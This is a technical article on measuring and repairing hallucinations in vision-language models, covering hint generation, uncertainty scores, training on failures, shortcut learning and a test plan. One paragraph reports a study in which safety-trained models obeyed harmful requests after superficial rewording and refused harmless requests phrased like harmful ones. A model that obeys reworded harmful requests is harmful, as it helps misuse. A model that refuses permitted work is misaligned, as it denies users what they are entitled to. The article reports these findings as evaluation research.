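Caution doesn't explain every improvement. On AMBER, the second caption test, CAAC lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 23.0%, while the share of real objects it mentioned fell only from 48.7% to 48.3%.

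The evidence that these methods weaken general ability is less clear. MMStar accuracy fell in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and method, but most changes were about a point or less, which is within the margin of error for 1,500 questions. InstructBLIP had the largest losses, falling from 32.0% to 28.3% with CEI and 28.5% with VCD, though AGLA and AFTER improved its accuracy. Accuracy on questions about fine details fell in 14 of the 18 combinations. When asked for the value of z in one question, LLaVA-NeXT with VCD answered 15, which appears in the picture, instead of 12. Fazli and colleagues suggest that VCD boosted 15 merely because it was visible.

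All three models are old, and the methods ran with their default settings, so newer models or careful tuning could give different results.

### Hints from a second model

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes only the prompt, so it works on models with hidden weights. A small model looks at the picture and question and writes a short hint. The target model then answers with the hint in its prompt. In the kitchen example, the hint might be "Check whether the object on the stove has a spout or a long handle." This directs the target model to the relevant evidence without revealing the answer.

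This can work only if errors are predictable. Hou and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on about 17,000 questions about photographs. GPT-5 sorted the errors into twelve failure modes:

- misidentified objects, scenes or activities
- attributes attached to the wrong object
- miscounting
- wrong spatial relations
- misread text
- misread charts or tables
- wrong calculations or comparisons
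- missing or misapplied knowledge
- mishandled negation or logic
- hallucination
- wrong answer format
- other failures

When two models failed the same question, their errors had the same label 71–76% of the time. A small classifier that saw only the question and picture could predict failures fairly well. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the classifier assigned the higher risk of failure to the one the model got wrong about 80% of the time.

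GPT-5 wrote each training hint from the correct answer and the target's mistake, then checked that the hint didn't reveal the answer. The team kept a hint only if the target answered correctly after receiving it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on these hints and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 when a hint corrected a wrong answer, −1 when it made a right answer wrong, −0.5 when a wrong answer stayed wrong, and 0 when a right answer stayed right.

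A hint can do harm as well as good. If B is the original accuracy, R the share of wrong answers repaired and H the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − B) × R − B × H

Claude 4.5 Haiku at first got 896 of the 1,145 test questions right and 249 wrong. Hints corrected 123 of the wrong answers but made 54 of the right ones wrong, a net gain of 69 answers, or 6.0 percentage points. Asking again without a hint corrected only 6% of the wrong answers.

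The next table compares hints with two ways of checking the model's answer. In self-checking, the model criticises its own answer and may change it. With a judge, a stronger model from the same company criticises the answer and the original model tries again. The hint writer was not trained on RealWorldQA, which consists mostly of driving scenes.

| Test and model | No help | Self-check | Judge | Hint |
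|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.3% | 77.9% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| A-OKVQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 87.7% | 86.8% | 90.6% |
| A-OKVQA, GPT-5 Nano | 84.4% | 85.2% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RealWorldQA, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 62.7% | 63.9% | 60.8% | 69.1% |
| RealWorldQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 65.1% | 68.2% | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| RealWorldQA, GPT-5 Nano | 70.1% | 72.0% | 80.3% | 75.6% |

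The controls suggest that the hints help by pointing to details in the particular picture. Hints written for a different picture gave no gain, and a checklist of all twelve failure modes didn't reliably improve accuracy. The hint writer also isn't just passing on its own answers, since it got only 77.6% of the A-OKVQA questions right when asked directly.

Gains were smaller on stronger models that already did well. GPT-5.2 rose from 90.2% to 91.1% on A-OKVQA, which could be chance. On RealWorldQA, however, it rose from 77.2% to 83.4%. Every test used multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show whether hints improve captions or other free text. Hints also made 16% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's right answers wrong on a test about film scenes, although its overall accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

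### Checking and filtering a finished answer

The judge's results show why evaluations of a checking method should count the right answers it spoils. On RealWorldQA, Claude 4.5 Haiku corrected 115 wrong answers because of its judge but abandoned 127 right ones. GPT-5 Nano gained ten points on the same test with GPT-5 Mini as its judge. Hou and colleagues attribute this gain to the large difference in ability between those two models.

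Rechecking an answer helps most when the model gets new evidence. Huang's survey cites experiments on text reasoning in which models that tried to correct themselves without outside feedback kept their errors or introduced new ones. For a picture, the new evidence might come from an enlarged crop, a text reader or an object detector.

A revision can also change an answer's meaning too much. The survey compares two programs that revised the same text answers using the same retrieved evidence. One raised the share of supported content by 12.9 percentage points but preserved the original meaning in only 16% of cases. The other raised the share by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90% of cases.

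A filter removes doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. One version, called conformal factuality, splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and drops those below a threshold. Suppose a caption mentions a stove (confidence score 0.97), a pan (0.88), a clock (0.55) and a kettle (0.41). A threshold of 0.6 removes the kettle, which the model invented, but also the clock, even if the image shows one. Developers use labelled examples to set the threshold so that, on average, the remaining claims are right at a chosen rate. That rate isn't guaranteed for any particular answer, and it holds only if future questions resemble the labelled ones.

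### Withholding uncertain answers

Offering a model the option to abstain is the simplest way to get it to do so, but it had little effect in one study. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added "None of the above" to questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 0.27% of the time and InternVL2.5-8B never did, although they got 27% and 31% of such questions wrong. When told to choose it if unsure, they did so only about 5% and 0.5% of the time.

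The team therefore measured uncertainty inside the model. In the final layer, each component of the internal vector pushes a token's score up or down. They treat upward pushes as evidence for the token and downward pushes as evidence against it. If the totals are e₊ and e₋, then for a single token

conflict = (1 − exp(−e₊)) × (1 − exp(−e₋))

ignorance = exp(−e₋)

When both totals are 2, there is strong evidence on both sides, so conflict is high (0.75) and ignorance is low (0.14). When both are 0.1, there is hardly any evidence, so conflict drops to 0.01 and ignorance rises to 0.90. The full method combines these values across the vocabulary and averages them over the answer. It runs the model only once, while methods that compare ten sampled answers took about ten times as long as answering once.

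The next table shows how well each measure separated wrong answers from right ones on the hallucination questions. The score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Measure | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | MoF-7B | Average |
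|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.611 | 0.855 | 0.761 |
| Ignorance | 0.716 | 0.591 | 0.768 | 0.553 | 0.657 |
| Entropy | 0.771 | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.660 | 0.640 | 0.696 | 0.500 | 0.624 |

Conflict did best on average, but only slightly better than entropy, a simpler measure, and it did much worse on InternVL. The new measures had a larger advantage on pictures unlike the training data, where ignorance averaged 0.948 and the best older method 0.694. A developer should test several measures on the model in question before choosing one.

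An AUROC of 0.761 still forces a hard choice between catching errors and keeping good answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 650 are right, about the average accuracy on these questions. If the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, different thresholds would give these results:

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers withheld | Answers shown | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
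|---|---|---|---|
| 91 of 350 | 33 of 650 | 876 | 30% |
| 197 of 350 | 130 of 650 | 673 | 23% |
| 315 of 350 | 396 of 650 | 289 | 12% |

Catching 90% of the errors would mean withholding 61% of the right answers. Huang's survey recommends reporting coverage (the share of questions answered) alongside the error rate among those answers, because a system can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions.

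The trade-off gets worse when errors are rare, as it does when filtering training data. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the middle threshold would withhold 190 correct answers to catch 28 wrong ones. That may be acceptable when a person can review the withheld answers, as in reading medical scans, but it would make an ordinary photo assistant frustrating to use.

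## Testing whether a fix generalises

After training a model on its failures, a developer can ask it the same questions again. Right answers show that the training had an effect, but the model may have memorised them. A fix is useful only if it also works on inputs that the developer never collected. Suppose a model used to report kettles in kitchens that had none, and a developer has trained it to stop. The fix could carry over to any of these:

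| Distance | Example |
|---|---|
| The repaired items | The kitchen photographs used in training |
| New items of the same kind | Other kitchens without a kettle, with the same question |
| The same skill in new images or wording | Drawings of kitchens, or "Can you see anything for boiling water?" |
| Related skills | Keyboards missing from desks, or objects in the wrong colour |
| Other models | The same training examples used on a different model |

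The second row describes held-out variants. The developer kept these items out of the repair data, but they are of the same kind as the repaired failures.

A fix can also damage abilities it wasn't aimed at, such as reading charts. It can also make the model over-correct, for instance by answering "no" whenever someone asks about a kettle. The model would then score 100% on kitchens without a kettle and 0% on kitchens with one.

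### A model trained on its own failures

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, tested one repair at most of these distances. They used existing annotations of photographs to write about 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions. The questions in each pair are about the same photograph and differ in one detail, such as whether there is exactly one toilet or exactly six, so that one answer is "yes" and the other is "no". A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always answering "yes" scores zero. The questions cover object presence, colour, position, counting and negation. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 22.2% of the pairs overall and 53.7% of those about position.

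One author checked 100 of these failures and found 45 model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. The team therefore had three other models answer the questions without the labels, and kept a pair only if the majority answers matched both labels. About a third of the pairs passed. The team used 12,000 pairs for training and set aside 3,000 with different photographs.

They fine-tuned the model to give the answer followed by the fact that supports it, as in "No, there is one truck, not six." To limit forgetting, they mixed in 12,000 general examples, two thirds of which used the original model's answers as targets.

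The obvious measure of success is repair accuracy, the share of held-out failures that the model gets right after training. It rose from 10.0% to 82.8%. (It didn't start at zero because the instructions in the test prompt differed slightly from those used to find the failures.)

### What repair accuracy missed

Qi and Wang then trained simple classifiers on the text of the questions alone. These got 73.2% of the held-out failures right, so the wording often revealed the answer. For example, only questions about a count of one used the singular. Answering "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones solved 78.7% of the counting pairs. The repaired model had learned such patterns too. When black images replaced the photographs, it still got 47.5% of the pairs right, compared with 1.9% before training.

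For a fairer test, the team drew 747 pairs without regard to whether the model failed them. One author labelled these from the photographs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The table compares this test with the held-out failures:

| Source of the answers | Held-out failures | Unselected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Classifiers that see only the question | 73.2% | 67.3% |
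| Model trained on verified failures | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Model trained on unverified failures | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Model trained on random verified pairs | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Model trained on the general examples only | 9.9% | 85.3% |

The repair did help, but a gain of 73 points on failures became a gain of 5 points on unselected pairs. The model had been wrong on 12.6% of these, and training fixed 73.8% of those errors while breaking 4.9% of the pairs it had got right:

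12.6 × 0.738 − 87.4 × 0.049 ≈ 9.3 − 4.3 = 5.0 points

Training on unverified failures made the model worse than it was at the start, although its repair accuracy looked respectable. The five benchmarks the team used during development didn't reveal this, because training on verified failures and training on unverified ones gave scores within 0.7 points of each other on all five.

To test whether choosing failures helps, a second model was trained on the random pairs. With the same random seed, the model trained on failures scored 8.5 points higher than this control on a final set of held-out failures, but only 0.8 points higher on unselected pairs, which could be chance. *VisionPsy-Nano* also used a random-data control and found that choosing failures helped only in document reading. A developer may therefore gain more from well-checked examples of a weak skill than from selecting the exact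 questions the model fails.

The results also varied widely between types of question:

| Type | Repair accuracy | Unselected pairs, before | Unselected pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 93.0% | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Counting | 90.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Negation | 88.9% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Object presence | 76.3% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Colour | 66.1% | 88.0% | 90.3% |

The improvement on position is real, since accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5% even on pairs whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. Most of the gain came from questions about above and below, where the original model got only 42.9% right. However, the test covers only clear cases. The labeller had to drop more than half of the sampled position pairs, usually because a question had no clear answer.

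The model got worse at negation despite a repair accuracy of 88.9%. The loss came entirely from negated questions about absent objects, such as "Is there no toaster?" for a picture without one, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. Accuracy on negated questions about present objects rose from 89.3% to 93.6%. Only 6% of the negation pairs in training concerned absent objects, so the model learned to answer negated questions as if the object were there.

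The held-out failures had nearly the same mix, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. Absent objects made up 19 of the 300 negation pairs in the held-out set, but half of those in the unselected test. If the unselected test had used the held-out set's mix, the same model would have appeared to improve on negation, from 89.2% to 91.8%.

### New wording, photographs and tasks

Rewording the questions lowered repair accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%. For position, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 76.8%. On the unselected position pairs, paraphrasing lowered the repaired model's score from 96.8% to 87.3%. The original model got only 62.0% of the paraphrased pairs right, so the repaired model kept most of its gain.

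Qi and Wang also tested the repaired model on photographs from another source, What'sUp, which contains staged pairs of objects, such as a scarf on, under or beside a table. They asked about two positions for each photograph, one true and one false. When one object was under the other, the share of photographs with both answers right fell from 84.5% before the repair to 26.4% after it. In 70.3% of these photographs, the repaired model correctly said that the object was under the other, but also said that it was on it.

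The model could still tell the two positions apart. It picked the right caption out of four for every photograph of an object under another. It also did well on these photographs when the questions used "below" and "above", which each appeared about 1,800 times in the repair questions, while "under" never appeared. A test with only one format or one choice of words would have overstated or understated how well the fix generalised.

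The largest loss of ability was on a task where the model sees two images and has to pick the one that matches a caption. It sees the same images with two opposite captions and must get both right. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.6%, because the repaired model often chose the same image for both captions. The original model had described the images before choosing, while the repaired one answered in a word or two. Asking the repaired model to describe the images first recovered 10.7 points on average.

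Training on the general examples alone caused almost the same drop, to 48.4%. These examples were meant to protect existing abilities but didn't include this task. Adding two-image examples recovered 12.4 points on average over five runs, with gains ranging from 2.6 to 28.9.

The team also chose four outside benchmarks before evaluating any repaired model on them. The repaired model gained 2.9 points on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, a test of basic visual skills, and lost 3.3 on BLINK, mostly on its two-image tasks. It showed no clear change on the rest.

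An apparent gain of 6.5 points on MMBench, a general test, came from the scoring program. The official scorer had failed to parse 7.4% of the original model's responses, and with a more tolerant scorer, the original and repaired models were practically equal. Repairs often change how a model phrases its answers, so a developer should check that the scorer parses both models' answers correctly.

This evidence comes from one model and mostly from template questions, and one person supplied all the human labels. The effects may differ in size for other repairs, but the same tests will apply.

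### The same accuracy without looking

A blind control can expose a problem even when accuracy doesn't change. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 57,000 multiple-choice questions about short clips, such as whether someone moves an object left or right. They first removed every question that the model could answer from the text alone in three out of three attempts. They then tested the model on the same kind of question and on Perception Test, which has different videos, questions and answer options:

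| Test | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question, before | 49.1% | 19.3% | 29.8 |
| Same kind of question, after | 89.6% | 49.8% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test, before | 61.1% | 21.3% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test, after | 61.1% | 38.3% | 22.8 |

Fine-tuning did not change accuracy on Perception Test with the video, but it raised accuracy without the video by 17.0 points. The contribution of the video, the difference between the two, therefore fell from 39.8 to 22.8 points. If the model had kept using the video as well as before and had also learned something useful from the text, its accuracy with the video should have risen. Instead, it replaced some of its use of the video with a shortcut, a pattern in the wording that happens to predict the answer. Such a model is likely to fail when that pattern predicts the wrong answer.

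Part of the rise may be a return to chance. The filter removed questions that the original model could answer blind, which pushed its blind score below chance. This can't explain the result on the training dataset, where the model scored 49.8% and guessing would score 25.7%.

Filtering the training questions didn't prevent the shortcut. The filter removes only the patterns that the original model can already exploit, and training can teach the model new ones. All seven models that Shin and colleagues trained gained at least 20 points on questions asked without the video.

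Their remedy, VETO, changes the training procedure. It records the model's internal activations on a few hundred questions without video and finds the main directions in which these vary. If the columns of U are those directions and ΔW is the change that training makes to a weight matrix, each step replaces ΔW with

ΔW × (I − UUᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the change that acts on those directions. On the trained kind of question, the model reached almost the same accuracy as with ordinary fine-tuning (89.2%). On Perception Test it reached 64.3%, and its accuracy without the video rose by only 4.9 points.

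Some of the ability gained through ordinary fine-tuning carried over despite the shortcut. On AoTBench, a test about the order of events, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.1%. With VETO, which suppresses the shortcut, accuracy reached 55.2%.

### When training attaches to the wording

Researchers found an early example of this problem in encoders such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits a picture. To make CLIP more sensitive to details, several teams had trained it on hard negatives, captions made wrong by one change. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added hard positives, captions that stay right after a change. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive.

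Let s(c) be the encoder's score for the original caption, s(n) for the hard negative and s(p) for the hard positive. Earlier tests required only s(c) > s(n). The new test also requires s(p) > s(n). These are the results when one word or phrase changes:

| Encoder | Original caption beats the wrong one | Both right captions beat the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| CLIP trained on hard negatives (DAC-LLM) | 87.6% | 48.9% |
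| CLIP trained on hard negatives by Kamath's team | 73.9% | 55.7% |
| The same with hard positives added | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

DAC-LLM gained 26 points on the old test but only 2 on the new one. Every altered caption in its training data was wrong, so it could succeed in training by giving any altered caption a low score. Kamath and colleagues then trained an encoder on altered captions that were still correct as well as wrong ones. It did better on the new test but worse on the old one, so a developer who used only the old test would have chosen the wrong encoder.

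Safety training can likewise teach a model to respond to surface wording. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that some phrasings in a widely used safety dataset occurred almost only in requests that a model should refuse, while others occurred mostly in harmless ones. Models trained on this data complied with some harmful requests after superficial rewording and refused harmless requests that were phrased like harmful ones. A safety test that uses the same phrasings as the training data would miss both errors.

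The team had better results with machine unlearning, which weakens a model's harmful knowledge instead of teaching it to associate certain requests with refusals. Unlearning reduced both compliance with harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. A safety repair therefore needs testing on rewordings of both kinds of request.

### Over-correction

CAST, the attention-steering method from Li and colleagues, shows how a better score can include an over-correction. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's popular variant include the full counts:

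| | Original model | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, answer "yes" | 1,360 | 1,277 |
| Object present, answer "no" | 140 | 223 |
| Object absent, answer "yes" | 274 | 120 |
| Object absent, answer "no" | 1,226 | 1,380 |

Accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6%, and the corrected model reported absent objects less than half as often as the original. But it missed 59% more of the objects that were present. At these error rates, it would be less accurate than the original if more than about 65% of users' questions were about objects that are present.

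Over-correction in captioning means saying less, as Fazli and colleagues found for several run-time methods. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that captions mentioned fewer real objects under most of the earlier methods it compared. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) finds the same problem in models repaired by preference training. For three of these models, cutting the original model's captions short reproduced most of the improvement on CHAIRᵢ. The paper recommends reporting hallucinations together with the share of real objects mentioned, and comparing the repaired model with the original at equal recall.

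A fix can also bias a model towards answering "yes". When Qi and Wang left out the general examples, the model had a repair accuracy of 84.1% and scored 93.6% on the unselected pairs, both slightly higher than the main version's scores. On RePOPE, however, its share of "yes" answers rose from 44.1% to 65.2%, and its precision fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. This bias didn't show up on questions in opposite pairs, so developers should also measure the share of "yes" answers on a test with different wording.

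### Repairs that carried over

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *VisionFoundry*, report one of the clearer successes. For ten visual skills, such as viewpoint and depth order, GPT-5.2 wrote questions, answers and image descriptions. An image generator drew the pictures, and Gemini 3 Pro checked that each picture supported its answer. Training on 1,000 examples per skill improved three different models on outside benchmarks:

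| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MiMo-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, both questions in a pair right | 35.3 → 42.0 | 43.3 → 57.3 | 42.7 → 46.7 |
| CV-Bench, two-dimensional | 67.3 → 72.4 | 74.3 → 79.0 | 70.4 → 71.7 |
| CV-Bench, three-dimensional | 66.0 → 76.5 | 72.3 → 83.7 | 74.4 → 75.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.0 → 66.9 | 65.9 → 67.5 | 63.0 → 64.6 |

The fix carried over from synthetic images to other images, and the same data worked on all three models, although Llama gained little on CV-Bench. The team also compared 4,000 ordinary examples with a mix of 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 synthetic ones. The mix did better on the perception benchmarks, so the synthetic data provided a benefit that extra ordinary data didn't.

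Earlier benchmarks had exposed these skills as weak, so this is mainly evidence about the same skills in new images. Scores on BLINK, which covers a broader range of visual tasks, barely changed for two of the models and rose 1.2 points for Llama. MiMo's score on MMBench rose from 50.5% to 81.6%. Such a large gain from 10,000 perception questions may partly reflect a change in answer format, as in Qi and Wang's experiment.

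*SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that training on 30 kinds of spatial question raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores on three outside benchmarks by 5.2 to 11.7 points. It attributes the gains to the diversity of the questions. That may be right, and training on a narrower set of the same size would test it.

Narrow training data gave less consistent results. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) trained models on pictures of two sets of coloured dots to work out how one set had to move to match the other. Training on 1,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the spatial part of BLINK from 88.8% to 93.2%, but with 5,000 or 10,000 examples the score fell back. Three of the four models they trained scored 11 to 30 points lower when the dots had new colours.

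Transfer between related skills depended on which skill the model was trained on. Training on circular grids helped with square ones, but training only on square grids lowered Qwen's accuracy on direction questions about circular grids from 51% to 26%. The model had learned the direction words for square grids and used them where they didn't apply. Training on 1,000 rotation questions left its accuracy on rotation at chance.

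*SIMIT* (2026) also shows that results depend on how well the training data matches the test. Synthetic data made for one benchmark usually helped on related ones, but data made for VizWiz, a test of everyday visual questions, lowered scores by 4.8% on an infographics test and by 10.4% on the Chinese version of MMBench.

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate what makes a fix generalise, but the controlled comparisons are more informative. VETO and the hard positives both improved results on unfamiliar material by making a superficial cue less useful during training. To fix errors about kettles, this means training on images of kitchens with and without a kettle, and asking about both in the same words.

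### A test plan

A developer can combine these lessons into one plan:

1. **Split the items by family before the repair.** A family contains a photograph, its edited versions and all rewordings of its questions. If some members go into training and others into the test, the model can pass by remembering the photograph. The test should also include questions that nobody selected for failure.
2. **Train a control on random data.** A second copy of the original model gets the same amount of equally well-checked data, chosen without regard to failure, and the same training settings.
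3. **Run a blind control.** It should cover both the original and the repaired model.
4. **Match "yes" and "no" answers.** Each question appears with one picture for which the answer is "yes" and another for which it is "no", and the results list both kinds of error.
5. **Keep an untouched ability set.** It should cover abilities outside the repair, several answer formats, tasks with more than one image, and harmless requests. The developer uses it only after settling on the repair.
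6. **Search for failures again.** The old list describes the old model, so the questioner needs fresh training against the repaired one.

Questions within a family are not independent, which makes a test less precise than its size suggests. If each family has m questions with an intraclass correlation ρ, then n questions provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 questions in families of five and ρ = 0.2, that is about 556. Asking each question several times and reporting pass^k would also show how dependable the right answers are.

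The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A model often reports common objects that aren't in the picture. A developer trains it on 5,000 such failures, keeps 1,000 from other families for testing, and sets the pass conditions in advance:

| Test (invented numbers) | Original | Random-data control | Repaired | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures | 10% | 42% | 88% | At least 20 points above the control | Pass |
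| Held-out failures, no image | 4% | 12% | 30% | At least 40 points below the score with images | Pass |
| Unselected questions, object absent | 80% | 88% | 96% | No fall | Pass |
| Unselected questions, object present | 94% | 93% | 72% | Falls by at most 2 points | **Fail** |
| Counting | 81% | 81% | 80% | Falls by at most 3 points | Pass |
| Comparing two images | 74% | 73% | 61% | Falls by at most 3 points | **Fail** |

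The repaired model now wrongly answers "no" for 28% of the objects that are present, up from 6%, although its result on the first test was excellent. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, its accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, while the random-data control reached 90.5%. The repaired model would be more accurate than the original only if more than 58% of users' questions were about absent objects. It has also lost much of its ability to compare images.

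The new search can help explain the losses, though it is not a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a person confirms 150 failures of the repaired model. In 60 of them the model denies that a visible object is present, and 45 of those objects cover less than 2% of the picture. The next round of training should then include questions about small visible objects, with the answer "yes", along with general examples that use two images. The developer then needs new test families, because the results from the first set have shaped the second repair.
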